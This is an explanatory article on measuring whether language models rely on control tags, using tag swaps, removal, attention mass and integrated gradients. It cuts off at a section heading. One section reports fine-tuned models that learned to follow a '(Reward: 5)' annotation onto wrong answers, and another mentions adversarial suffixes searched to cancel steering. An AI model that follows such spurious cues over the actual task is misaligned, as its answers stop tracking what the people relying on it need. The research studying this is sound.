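# Testing whether control tags steer a language model, using attention mass and integrated gradients

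## Control tags and what it means for a model to use one

A control tag is a short marker, one or more tokens long, that developers place before a text to name a property the text should have. After training on many tagged examples, a model can write to match a tag supplied by a user, so the tag FORMAL should produce a formal message. It is harder to tell whether a given model relies on the tag, because a message can be formal for other reasons, such as formal opening words from the user. Researchers test for reliance by changing the tag and observing the output. They also examine the model's internals using attention mass (the share of attention that falls on the tag) and integrated gradients (a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the input tokens). Both kinds of test require an account of how a language model computes and what "relying on a tag" could mean.

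### From tokens to a prediction

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

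log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, which is the negative of this sum, usually averaged per token. All logarithms here are natural, so their unit is the nat.

Most of the models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which take the tag, the prompt and the text written so far as a single sequence. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes an early large model of this type, whose parts are still typical. Each token first becomes an embedding, a learned list of numbers (1,280 in CTRL) that also carries the token's position. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in CTRL, each with an attention block and a small feedforward network. In the attention block, several heads run in parallel, 16 in CTRL. At each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one,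 turns the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of information from those positions. A causal mask excludes later positions. The feedforward network transforms the numbers at each position separately. Each block adds its output to its input, and the running total at a position is called its residual stream. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

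Only attention moves information from one position to another. A tag can therefore affect a prediction ten tokens later only if attention heads carry information from the tag's position to the position of the prediction, either directly or through the tokens in between.

### How tags get into a model

Conditioning text on named attributes is older than today's large models, but CTRL did it at scale, with 1.63 billion parameters. Keskar and colleagues collected 140 GB of text from sources such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews and 45 Reddit forums, and put a code for the source at the start of every training sequence. The model learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given a code c. The formula is the same sum as before, except that every token's prediction also depends on c. Given the opening words "A knife", CTRL wrote a stabbing scene with the code for horror stories and "A knife is a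 tool and this one does the job well" with the code for reviews.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used only two tags, one for good text and one for bad. In the toxicity experiment, a classifier scored every sentence of the training data. Sentences that passed a threshold got the good tag and the rest got the bad one, so the model still learned from toxic text, but with that text labelled as bad. When the trained model generated text starting from the good tag, its samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, against 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training.

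These models were trained with tags from the start. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can also add them. In *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter conversation model with 217 style tags, such as Scholarly or Sympathetic, placing the tag between the conversation so far and the reply. They made three versions, with tags in 0%, 75% or 100% of the training examples. Leaving some examples untagged keeps a model usable without a tag.

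Later work has used tags mainly to make training more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed each web page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, a method they call MeCo. They computed the loss on the page's text alone, so the model never had to predict the tag. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, instead spread the untagged 10% evenly through training. In their experiments, full web addresses sped up learning. Topic and format tags did not, but they steered the output well, so how much a tag speeds up training is a poor guide to how well it steers the model afterwards.

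Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, took the control signal out of the text sequence. Their Mancelle models have a separate encoder for it, which the text-writing part can read from but cannot write to. The signal for each segment of text lists which semantic features are present or absent, from a vocabulary of 844 in the 3-billion-parameter model. This is not strictly a control tag, since it isn't placed before the text, but it addresses a weakness of tags in decoder-only models, where the tag competes with everything else in the sequence. When the researchers searched automatically for adversarial suffixes to cancel the steering, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its score for the intended concept, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steered by an ordinary written instruction, kept 26%.

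### A running example

Take a decoder-only model that a delivery firm has fine-tuned on help-desk messages. Nine in ten training messages carry a tag, FORMAL or CASUAL in equal numbers, and the tenth carries none. A tagged example consists of a start-of-text token, the tag as two tokens (the word and a colon) and then the message. The test input is

FORMAL: Your parcel is at the depot.

That makes ten tokens: one for the start, two for the tag and seven for the sentence with its full stop. The model has to predict the eleventh. To keep the arithmetic small, let only two words be possible, "Please" (collect it by Friday) and "Just" (grab it by Friday). The invented probabilities are:

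| Tag | "Please" | "Just" |
|---|---|---|
| FORMAL | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| CASUAL | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tag effect is the change in the log-probability of a given token or text when the tag is removed or replaced with another tag or a neutral one. For "Please", comparing FORMAL with CASUAL gives ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 nats, while comparing FORMAL with no tag gives ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 nats. Because the tag effect can differ even for the same model and input, a reported number means little unless the reader knows what the tag was compared with.

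### Three senses of "use"

Saying that this model uses its tag could mean that the output depends on whether a tag is present (the presence claim), that it depends on which tag is present (the identity claim), or that the text gains the property the tag names (the property claim).

If "Please" instead had probability 0.7 after either tag and 0.5 after none, the presence claim would be true but the identity claim would be false, because swapping FORMAL for CASUAL would change nothing. Fine-tuning could produce this result if the model had learned only that a tag means a help-desk message follows. With the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the identity claim is true, but the property claim can still be false. The model might continue with "Please just grab it, ok?", which is informal despite the politer first word.

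A model can depend heavily on the mere presence of a tag. Gao and colleagues trained one model only on tagged pages and then tested it without tags. It averaged 50.3 over ten benchmark tasks, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without tags. This gap doesn't show whether the model could tell one domain name from another.

An example from Fan and colleagues supports the identity claim. They had a model continue a sentence about why Julius Caesar was assassinated, under a tag for fashion and beauty blogs, and the continuation soon drifted to Roman wardrobes. They then amplified the tag by computing the next-token scores with the tag and with an empty one, and multiplying the difference by a factor. At a factor of 4, the continuation matched the tag's topic but got the history wrong, with Caesar dying because "he wore too much jewelry."

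The property claim is the hardest to establish. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, notes that conditional models place no hard constraints on their output, so a tag only shifts probabilities. Smith and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether replies showed the requested style. It found the style in 11% to 32% of replies with the tag, depending on the model, the conversations and the mix of styles, and in about 1% without it. The low percentages are weak evidence against the property claim, because the classifier recovered the assigned style of human-written test replies only 13% of the time. People who chatted with the models and picked the style from five options were right 35% and 41% of the time for the two tag-trained versions, compared with 14% to 18% for untagged conversations. The tags therefore changed the style, but often too weakly for readers to identify it.

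A text can also gain the property without any tag training. Gao and colleagues found that putting Wikipedia's address before the text made samples from an ordinary model less toxic, though the reduction was smaller than with the MeCo model. Web text contains many such addresses, and an ordinary model has learned what tends to follow them. Similarly, part of the effect of a tag called FORMAL may come from the English word. But training doesn't require a meaningful name. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the benchmark average stayed at 56.7.

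### Why a model may ignore its tag

Training rewards a model for attending to a tag only so far as the tag improves its predictions. Castillo and colleagues work out the amount in an appendix. Let C be the text so far, Y the next L tokens and F the control signal. The entropy H(Y | C) is the lowest average loss on Y that any predictor can reach from C alone, and H(Y | C, F) is the lowest it can reach from C and F together. A model's expected loss equals the relevant entropy plus a penalty, never negative, for the mismatch between its probabilities and the true ones. A model whose output does not depend on F can at best match the true probabilities given C, so its loss cannot fall below H(Y | C). The price of ignoring the signal is the gap between the two floors, the conditional mutual information:

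I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

Per token, this is I(Y; F | C)/L. It is zero exactly when Y and F are independent given C, meaning that the tag adds no information about the continuation beyond what the preceding text provides.

In the running example the sentence about the depot is equally common in both registers. A model that ignores the tag has to average over them and gives "Please" 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Its lowest possible loss on the next word is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. A model that takes the tag into account can get down to −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500, so ignoring the tag costs 0.193 nats. Now let some messages open with a greeting that is commoner in formal ones, and leave the 0.8 and 0.2 as they were:

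| Chance that the message is FORMAL, given the text so far | Best estimate for "Please" without the tag | Cost of ignoring the tag, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.073 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 0.008 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | 0 |

If "Dear Ms Okafor" occurs only in formal messages, the tag adds no information for predicting the words after that greeting. Even without such a greeting, a choice between two tags carries at most ln 2 = 0.693 nats for a whole message, or 0.007 nats per token over a hundred tokens. Most of that tends to fall on the first few words, before the register is obvious. Average loss over long texts can therefore hardly show whether a model uses such a tag.

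The number of values a tag can take limits how much information it can give a model, but is a poor guide to how much of that information the model will use. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that quality scores to one decimal place sped up training, while scores rounded to three levels did not. A set of 576 topic-and-format labels, which can hold more information than the finer scores, also brought no speed-up.

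Experiments confirm the role of the preceding text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated artificial sentences from a family of grammars and put up to five tokens in front to identify the grammar. They replaced these with neutral tokens in half of the training examples. The models' loss was clearly lower when the informative tokens were present. Without them, and given only five tokens of text, the models trained with three or five such tokens completed a sentence grammatically 7% and 0% of the time, compared with 81% for a model trained without any. Given 25 tokens of text, which was enough to make up for the missing tag, all the models scored between 82% and 88%.

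Castillo and colleagues apply the same reasoning by splicing their training documents, so that the preceding text predicts what comes next less well and the signal is more useful. In a comparison of 400-million-parameter models, splicing raised steerability at full strength by 12.2% with no change in fluency. The increase is in the direction the theory predicts, though it comes from only one comparison between earlier training runs.

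A tag can affect a model's predictions even when it adds no information. Smith and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on human-written replies. For the model that had seen tags in 75% of its examples, perplexity was 10.15 with no tag and 9.49 when a classifier chose the tag by looking at the reply. When the classifier saw only the previous remark, perplexity rose to 11.14. The model followed this tag and predicted worse, even though a tag computed from the conversation so far has zero mutual information with the reply, given that conversation.

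The formula therefore gives the extra loss from ignoring a tag on data like the model's training data, but it doesn't determine what the model does on other data. Suppose every training message that opens with "Dear Ms Okafor" is tagged FORMAL. A model that relies on the tag and a model that relies on the greeting then reach exactly the same loss. They differ only when the formal greeting appears with a CASUAL tag. Training never contained that input, so someone has to construct it to find out which model they have.

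## Swapping, removing and mismatching the tag

To create a mismatched input, a researcher takes a message that opens with "Dear Ms Okafor", changes its tag from FORMAL to CASUAL and leaves every other token alone. The researcher then runs the model on both versions. Since the inputs differ only in the tag, any difference between the predictions is due to the tag. Attention mass and integrated gradients are less direct, so researchers check them against edits like this one.

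### Scoring a fixed text under two tags

Let x be a text of n tokens, c its tag and c′ the replacement. The tag effect on x is

log p(x | c) − log p(x | c′) = Σₜ [log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log p(xₜ | c′, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

A program feeds the model the same text x under each tag and records the probability of each token of x. The model doesn't generate any text, so the result has no sampling noise. Comparing the probabilities across tags shows at which tokens the tag matters.

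In the running example, suppose the sentence about the depot continues with the six tokens "Please collect it by Friday." "Please" contributes the 1.39 nats already computed. Only two continuations are possible, so after "Please" every token has probability 1 under both tags and contributes nothing. The tag effect on the whole continuation is 1.39 nats, or 0.23 nats per token. If the continuation were a hundred tokens long and the tag still affected only the first, the average would be 0.014 nats per token.

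Averages should therefore be reported with the number of tokens they cover. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, delete one word of a prompt at a time and measure the change in the average log-probability of the model's original response. They treat a change of 0.1 nats per token as substantial. By that threshold, the FORMAL tag has a substantial effect on the six-token continuation but not on the hundred-token one. They also ignore the sign, since a change in either direction shows dependence. For a control tag, the sign matters because it shows whether the tag makes matching text more likely. The tag effect for "Just grab it by Friday." is −1.39, which means the tag makes that sentence less likely.

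A fixed text gives information only about the tokens it contains. To compare the two complete predictions at one position, researchers use a divergence between the distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With p for FORMAL and q for CASUAL, it is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83 nats. This is the average tag effect on the next token if that token is drawn from the model's own predictions under FORMAL. *Right Reset* (Vegeto, 2026) points out that tokens in an existing text are not drawn that way. Averaging the tag effect over human-written messages therefore does not estimate the divergence.

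Jiang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and takes the mean of the results. Here the average is 0.5 for each word, and the divergence is 0.193 nats. This equals the increase in loss from ignoring the tag, computed earlier for the same sentence, because with two equally common tags both quantities are the information the tag carries about the next word. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit and can become very large if q gives a token almost no probability.

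*Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, 2021) gives some evidence that a shift in log-probability reflects what a person would recognise as use. It tested a measure of the same form, scoring reference translations with and without the preceding sentences and averaging the difference. On a test of German pronouns that requires those sentences, the values for single examples correlated modestly, at about 0.37, with whether the context had turned a wrong choice into a right one. The training experiments give stronger evidence. Masking random words in the current sentence made the context more useful to the model, and the measure rose with the masking rate. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) extends the measure to single sentences and words.

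### What to put in the tag's place

The swap effect of 1.39 nats on "Please" is the sum of 0.47 nats between FORMAL and no tag and 0.92 nats between no tag and CASUAL. Running the untagged version as well as the two tagged ones can considerably change how a swap effect is interpreted. Gao and colleagues gave their model commonsense questions under two different web addresses and under none. Accuracy was 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an imageboard known for offensive posts. Adding the trivia site's address therefore accounted for 6.2 points of the 7.3-point gap between the two sites.

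Removing the tag also tests the presence claim, which swapping tags cannot do. In the earlier example, "Please" had probability 0.7 after either tag and 0.5 without one, so removal has an effect of ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 nats.

But a removal effect can be large for a reason unrelated to steering: the model may never have learned to work without a tag. Higuchi and colleagues give a formal account of this. To predict well from text alone, a model has to work out which tag the text would have had and then average over the possibilities:

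p(next | text) = Σ p(tag | text) × p(next | tag, text)

Training with tags helps the model learn the second factor but weakens its learning of the first, because the model can read the tag. The usual remedy is to leave some training examples untagged. Fernandes and colleagues insist on a single model trained both with and without context, since a difference between two separately trained models might come from their architecture, training or random seeds. When Gao and colleagues mixed in 10% of pages without addresses, the benchmark average without tags was 56.4, compared with 50.3 for the model trained only on tagged pages. Including untagged examples isn't always enough, as the poor results of Higuchi and colleagues' models on short texts showed.

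Deleting any word changes a prediction a little. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a model's most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%. Deleting an "and" from the earlier text lowered this to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely word, at 12.1%. It is therefore sensible to compare the effect of deleting a tag with that of deleting an unimportant word. Deletion also shifts all later tokens to earlier positions, which may be harmless. Vegeto deleted entire openings of texts and got equivalent results on the model Qwen2.5 whether or not the remaining tokens kept their old position numbers.

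Replacing the tag with a neutral one of the same length, such as "NOTE:", avoids shifting the positions of later tokens. This isolates the information about register if the model infers no register from NOTE. If training never included NOTE as a tag, the model may respond to the word's ordinary meaning or to its novelty.

Swapping FORMAL and CASUAL avoids both problems, since the model has seen each tag thousands of times. However, it may not have seen the new combination of tag and text. A formal greeting under a CASUAL tag is unusual input, which could be enough to make predictions worse. A second model, trained on the same examples with the tags shuffled among them, can test for this. It sees each tag as often as the original model does, but the tags carry no information about the text. If it reacts to a swap as strongly as the original model, the reaction is not due to a learned link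 between tag and text.

Tags can also be shuffled at test time, which keeps each tag's frequency the same and breaks only the match with the text. With two equally common tags, though, about half the messages end up with their original tag, so the average effect is about half that of a full swap.

### Wrong headers in CAD programs

*Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (Xiao, 2026) combined most of these controls in one experiment. The model had to complete computer-aided design (CAD) programs that draw a flat profile and extend it into a solid part. Xiao fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small code model, on 10,000 programs, each with a header naming which of five features the part had: a circular profile, a polygonal profile, a thin shape, a tall shape or multiple parts. The header served as the control tag and came in two versions, a comment in plain words (the text header)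 and a set of special tokens (the token header).

At test time, the model received the first 40% of a program it had not seen, with that program's header, another program's header, or no header, and wrote the rest. The test used 400 programs and three training runs for each kind of model. Xiao also trained a model without any headers, and a control model on text headers shuffled among the programs. The main score, found by running each finished program and measuring the solid, was the share of the intended features that the solid had, leaving out multiple parts. A program that failed to run scored zero. A second score came from searching the program's text for patterns with the same detector that had written the headers.

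| Training | Header at test | Features in the solid | Features in the text | Programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No headers | none | 0.406 | 0.655 | 60.3% |
| Text headers | correct | 0.523 | 0.881 | 62.6% |
| Text headers | another program's | 0.325 | 0.533 | 63.8% |
| Text headers | removed | 0.243 | 0.296 | 85.5% |
| Token headers | correct | 0.376 | 0.815 | 47.7% |
| Token headers | another program's | 0.254 | 0.489 | 50.7% |
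| Token headers | removed | 0.238 | 0.303 | 82.8% |
| Shuffled text headers | correct | 0.343 | – | 54.6% |
| Shuffled text headers | another program's | 0.340 | – | 54.8% |

Swapping the text header lowered the main score by 0.198, and removing it lowered the score by 0.280. Testing only removal would have overestimated how much the header's content matters. The header-trained model was trained only on programs with headers. Without a header, it wrote programs that usually ran, but 59% of those that ran had none of the intended features.

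The shuffled control lost only 0.003 when its header changed from correct to wrong. It received the same wrong headers for the same programs as the ordinary model, so the ordinary model's loss depends on the link it had learned between headers and programs. Although the control was weaker, its score was high enough to show a larger loss. Among programs that ran, it scored 0.628 with correct headers and 0.621 with wrong ones, while the ordinary model fell from 0.836 to 0.510.

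The wrong headers also made the features they named more common in the output. Among programs that were not supposed to be polygonal, thin or tall, a wrong text header naming one of these features raised its frequency by 31 to 35 percentage points. For circles the increase was only 1.6 points. The command that draws a circle comes early in a program, so the 40% that the model received often already determined whether there would be a circle. Similarly, the tag FORMAL has no further effect when a formal greeting has already set the tone.

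With a wrong header, the model did worse than the model trained without headers, by 0.081 for text headers. Many of the 400 programs share an opening, and counting each distinct opening once reduces the deficit to 0.058, with a 95% interval from 0.026 to 0.089. The shuffled control can't explain this deficit, because it scored about 0.06 below the no-header model whichever header it got. *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that uses part-of-speech tags to help label words of Irabu, a Ryukyuan language, with their meanings. That model had trained only on correct tags, and on the 34 test words with a wrong tag it scored 0.218, compared with 0.494 for a model that used no part-of-speech tags.

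The benefit of a correct header depended heavily on the scoring method. A correct text header raised the score by 0.226 over the no-header model, and a correct token header by 0.161, when the scoring used the same detector that had generated the headers. When Xiao measured the solids instead, the gains were 0.117 and −0.031. Nearly all of the difference comes from programs that didn't run, which the detector credits for containing the right patterns. These programs account for 0.175 of the 0.192 drop in the token header's gain. Where both models' programs ran, the token header still helped by about 0.19. It steered the shape of the part but made the program more likely to fail, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

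If a test of the property claim uses the same classifier that assigned the tags in training, the model may have learned to produce whatever the classifier scores highly, and the score would then overstate how well the tag works. An independent measure has faults too. The one used here gave the original human-designed programs only 0.567, largely because many of them failed to run after conversion to the experiment's format.

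### A cue that accompanied only correct answers

Xiao's headers were meant to steer the model. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) asked whether a model will come to depend on an annotation that is merely present in its training data. They fine-tuned three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, in which the correct option always carried the note "(Reward: 5)" and the others "(Reward: 0)". The note is not strictly a control tag, since it stands beside an answer and does not name a property of the text to come. But it is a very clear case of the problem of the formal greeting, because answering the question and following the note lead to the same training loss.

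When Jia and Wu moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models fine-tuned with the notes chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 16% for models fine-tuned without them. When Jia and Wu removed the notes, the models fine-tuned with them still answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly on average, so an evaluation without notes would have revealed little wrong.

The models' scores for the answer letters show why. On Qwen3-8B, Jia and Wu subtracted the score of the correct option from that of a chosen wrong one. This difference equals the difference in log-probability, because softmax normalizes both options by the same sum. It averaged −23.7 with the high reward on the correct option, −13.4 with no notes and +22.9 with the high reward on the wrong option. Removing the notes raised the difference by 10.3 nats but left the correct option well ahead, while moving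 the high reward to the wrong option raised it by 46.6 nats and put that option ahead.

The experiments also included placements that carried no information about the correct answer. With the high reward on a random option, the models chose that option on at least 99% of questions, and their accuracy dropped to between 22% and 26%, about how often the note landed on the correct answer by chance. With the high reward on every option, the nearest equivalent of a neutral tag, two of the models kept most of their accuracy, at 80% and 74%, but Gemma-2-9B fell to 37%, compared with 84% for the version fine-tuned without notes. A researcher therefore can't assume that an uninformative tag is neutral for a given model.

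The dependence did not require the meaning of the word "Reward", since models trained with the nonsense word "Florp" in its place followed a misplaced note just as often. The note's reliability in training mattered much more. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen3-8B followed a misplaced note 5% of the time if notes had been right in half of the training examples, and 95% of the time if they had always been right. Notes on about 1% of 6,000 training questions were enough for a misplaced note to cut Gemma's accuracy to 48%, compared with 82% for a model trained on none, although the two figures come from test sets of different sizes. An instruction to ignore the notes made almost no difference.

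### Limits of changing the tag

These results apply to the inputs tested. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on "Reward" followed a misplaced note on 97% of questions when the note used that word, 55% when it used "Temperature" and 23% when it used "Cost". The ranking of such words was different with other models and prompt templates. In the CAD study, the comparison with the no-header model only makes sense if that model is given the opening of a program. Without one, none of its 100 attempts produced a program that ran.

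A tag's effect on a fixed text may not predict what the model writes when it generates freely. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), which scores fixed answers after a fixed chain of reasoning, notes that this does not show whether the prompt caused any step of the reasoning, and that a change in score need not change the answer. A model can also follow a note in its written answers when its next-token scores do not show it. Jia and Wu trained one model on general instructions without any notes. Its next-token scores for the answer letters favoured option A on nearly every question, wherever the high reward was placed, yet it followed the misplaced note in 60% of the answers it wrote out.

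Swapping the tag, even across many prompts, texts and generated answers, doesn't show how the tag reaches the prediction. A model may draw on the tag directly at every word, or the first few words of the message may pick up the register from the tag and later words may depend only on those. Both routes can produce the same tag effect. Telling them apart requires intervening inside the model, for example by blocking attention to the tag one layer at a time, as in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026). Integrated gradients, with the other tag as the baseline input, can divide the tag effect among the tag's tokens, but they don't show the route either. Attention weights at least show which positions each head draws on.

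## What attention mass on a tag measures

When a model predicts the word after "Your parcel is at the depot.", each attention head takes a weighted average over the ten tokens so far. Two of those tokens belong to the tag, and the attention mass on the tag is their share of the weight. A researcher can measure it in a single run of the model without editing the input. But attention mass describes how a head mixes its inputs, which can be quite different from how much the tag affects the prediction.

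### From scores to mass

A head computes a query vector q from the vector at the current position, and a key vector k from the vector at each position it can read. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, give the standard formula for the attention weight from position i to position j:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and in a decoder-only model the sum runs over positions 1 to i. The formula is a softmax, so the weights from one position add up to 1. The attention mass at position i adds up those that fall on the tag:

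mᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ, summed over the tag's tokens j

Suppose that at the full stop, where the model predicts the eleventh token, one head scores the word FORMAL at 2, the colon at 1 and the other eight tokens at 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and eight ones, which add up to 18.11. FORMAL gets a weight of 0.41 and the colon 0.15, so the tag's mass is 0.56. If there were a hundred other tokens instead of eight, all still scoring 0, the mass would fall to 0.09 even though the tag matched the query just as well. Interpreting a mass therefore requires a comparison level, which is the mass we would expect if the tag had no special role.

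### The choices behind a reported figure

Each head has its own mass at each position, so CTRL, with 768 heads, produces 768 masses for every token it predicts. Any single figure is a summary of these. If one head had a mass of 0.9 and the other 767 each had 0.01, the mean would be 0.011 and the maximum 0.9. The mean is low even though one head, which may be the one that matters, attends strongly to the tag. The maximum, however, may well be high for almost any token, because only one of the 768 heads has to attend strongly to it.

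*InfoMem* (2026) defines two such summaries to score how useful a candidate context is for an answer. Both average the weights over the final layer's heads and then over the answer's tokens. One adds up the weights on all the context's tokens, and the other takes only the largest. For the head in the running example, the sum is 0.56 and the largest weight is 0.41. The sum tends to be higher for longer tags, while the largest weight doesn't reflect attention spread over several tokens.

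The position where the mass is measured can matter even more. A decoder-only model predicts each token at the position before it, so the mass relevant to predicting "Please" is at the full stop, and the mass at "Please" is relevant to predicting "collect". *InfoMem*'s formulas use the positions of the answer tokens, which are one step later than the positions that predicted them. Averaging over the whole prompt includes other uses of attention, such as a head's processing of "parcel". It also includes positions near the start, where the tag makes up a large share of the tokens a head can attend to.

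Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, show how much attention measurements depend on the positions where attention is read. They studied language models used as classifiers, which choose among given answers without writing text. For 3,279 questions, they ranked the passages of a document by the attention they received and checked whether human annotators had marked the top passage as evidence. With a classifier built on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, they had done so 15.6% of the time when attention was read at the last position only, and 76.4% when it was averaged over the last four. With one built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same change lowered the figure from 64.9% to 45.3%. These figures measure agreement with human annotators, not an effect on the model's output, but a measure that changes this much when three more positions are included can't be interpreted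 unless the positions are known.

Attention mass isn't meaningful in some layers. Many layers of Gemma 4 use sliding-window attention, in which a position can attend only to the 1,024 tokens before it. Once a tag at the start of the text is further back than that, its mass in these layers is zero regardless of what the model has learned. Many layers of recent Qwen models use linear attention, which has no softmax weights to add up. Cheng and colleagues excluded both kinds of layer.

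When the model generates the text, it writes different messages under FORMAL and CASUAL, so a difference in attention mass between the two tags may come from the messages. If the researcher instead supplies the same message under both tags, the positions match one for one.

### Mass as a mixing weight

The queries and keys determine only the weights. What a head passes on is a third vector for each token, its value vector, which the head computes from the token's current vector and converts to the size of the residual stream. If vⱼ is the value vector of token j after this conversion, the head's output at a position is

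y = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

Now split the sum into the tag's tokens and all the others. Let u be the mean value vector of the tag's tokens and r that of the other tokens, both weighted by attention. Since the tag's weights add up to m and the others to 1 − m,

y = m·u + (1 − m)·r

Attention blocking sets the tag's weights to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again. The rest keep their proportions, so the output becomes r. The change due to the tag is

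y − r = m·(u − r)

The mass is therefore a mixing weight. It determines what fraction of the way the output moves from r towards u, but not how far apart the two are. If the tag's value vector is close to the average of the others, blocking the tag barely changes the output, even at a mass of 0.9.

The later layers determine how the change affects the prediction. They may amplify it, cancel it or leave it unused, and another head may supply the same information. For small changes, the gradient g of the log-probability of "Please" with respect to the head's output can summarise all of this. Each entry of g is the rate at which the log-probability changes as the corresponding number in the output changes. The tag's effect through this head is then approximately m·(u − r)·g, where the second dot is a dot product. Attention mass measures only the first factor, m. It is never negative, so a head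 can have the same mass on a tag that makes "Please" more likely as on one that makes it less likely.

To see how far apart mass and effect can be, imagine two very simple models, each with one head whose output is a single number, the logarithm of the probability of "Please" divided by that of "Just". The numbers are invented so that both models make the same prediction:

| | Large mass | Small mass |
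|---|---|---|
| Attention mass on the tag, m | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Mean value of the tag's tokens, u | 1.4 | 12.0 |
| Mean value of the other tokens, r | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Output | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Output with the tag blocked | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "Please" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of "Please" with the tag blocked | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Blocking the tag lowers the log-probability of "Please" by 0.02 nats in the model with the large attention mass and by 0.37 nats in the model with the small mass. The effect in the first model could be small because the message already opens with "Dear Ms Okafor", so the other tokens indicate the formal register.

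By the same arithmetic, if FORMAL and CASUAL receive the same mass m and the rest of the head's output stays the same, swapping them changes the output by m times the difference between their value vectors. A head could give a mass of 0.8 to any tag and get the same value vector from each, so a large mass does not establish the identity claim.

### The indirect route

A head can read the tag directly, but information from the tag can also reach the prediction through the tokens in between. Suppose that in the first layer of a two-layer model, the word "Your" attends to the tag with a mass of 0.6, so its residual stream now carries the register. In the second layer, the full stop attends to "Your" with a weight of 0.5 and to the tag with almost none. If the full stop also gave the tag almost no weight in the first layer, its attention mass on the tag is close to zero in both layers, yet the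 tag may still determine the next word. Blocking attention to the tag only from the full stop would make almost no difference, but blocking it from every position would remove the effect.

*Label Words are Anchors* (2023) gives evidence that transformers use intermediate tokens this way. It studies prompts that contain a few solved examples, each ending in a label word such as "Positive". It hypothesizes that the label words collect information from their examples in early layers, and that the last position reads this information from them in deeper layers. In the deeper layers, the attention from the last position to each label word correlated strongly with the label the model predicted. The hypothesis predicts this correlation, although the correlation alone doesn't show that the model draws on those words.

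A tag can also act through words the model has already written. If the tag leads the model to open with "Dear Ms Okafor", the model can base the register of later words on that greeting, and attention from those words to the tag may drop even though the tag led to the greeting. Swapping the tag in front of a fixed message changes the information stored at each token, so the result includes the tag's indirect effect through the residual streams. The swap leaves the greeting unchanged, so the tag's effect through the written words is included only if the model generates the message again.

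In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) studied how influence passes through written words in conversations between customers and software agents. In one example, an airline's agent promises that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The promise rests on the agent's earlier message deciding that the customer was eligible, and that decision rests on an illness the customer had mentioned. Scoring all earlier messages at once gave the highest score to the result of the cancellation, which contained nothing about insurance. On a set of airline and retail conversations, attention averaged over all layers and heads of Llama-3.1-8B found 18.6% of the original sources. When Tang and colleagues applied the same measure step by step, tracing each message back to the one it rested on, it found 89.1%.

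Much of that gain comes from the stepwise tracing rather than from attention itself, since a measure based only on text similarity also improved, from 39.8% to 76.5%. The reference answers also came from language models, and no one checked them by removing messages and rerunning the agent. Still, the same failure is to be expected for a control tag in a long message. Attention mass at the thirtieth word can be small because the tag has no influence or because its influence is already in the first five words.

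### The dispute over attention as explanation

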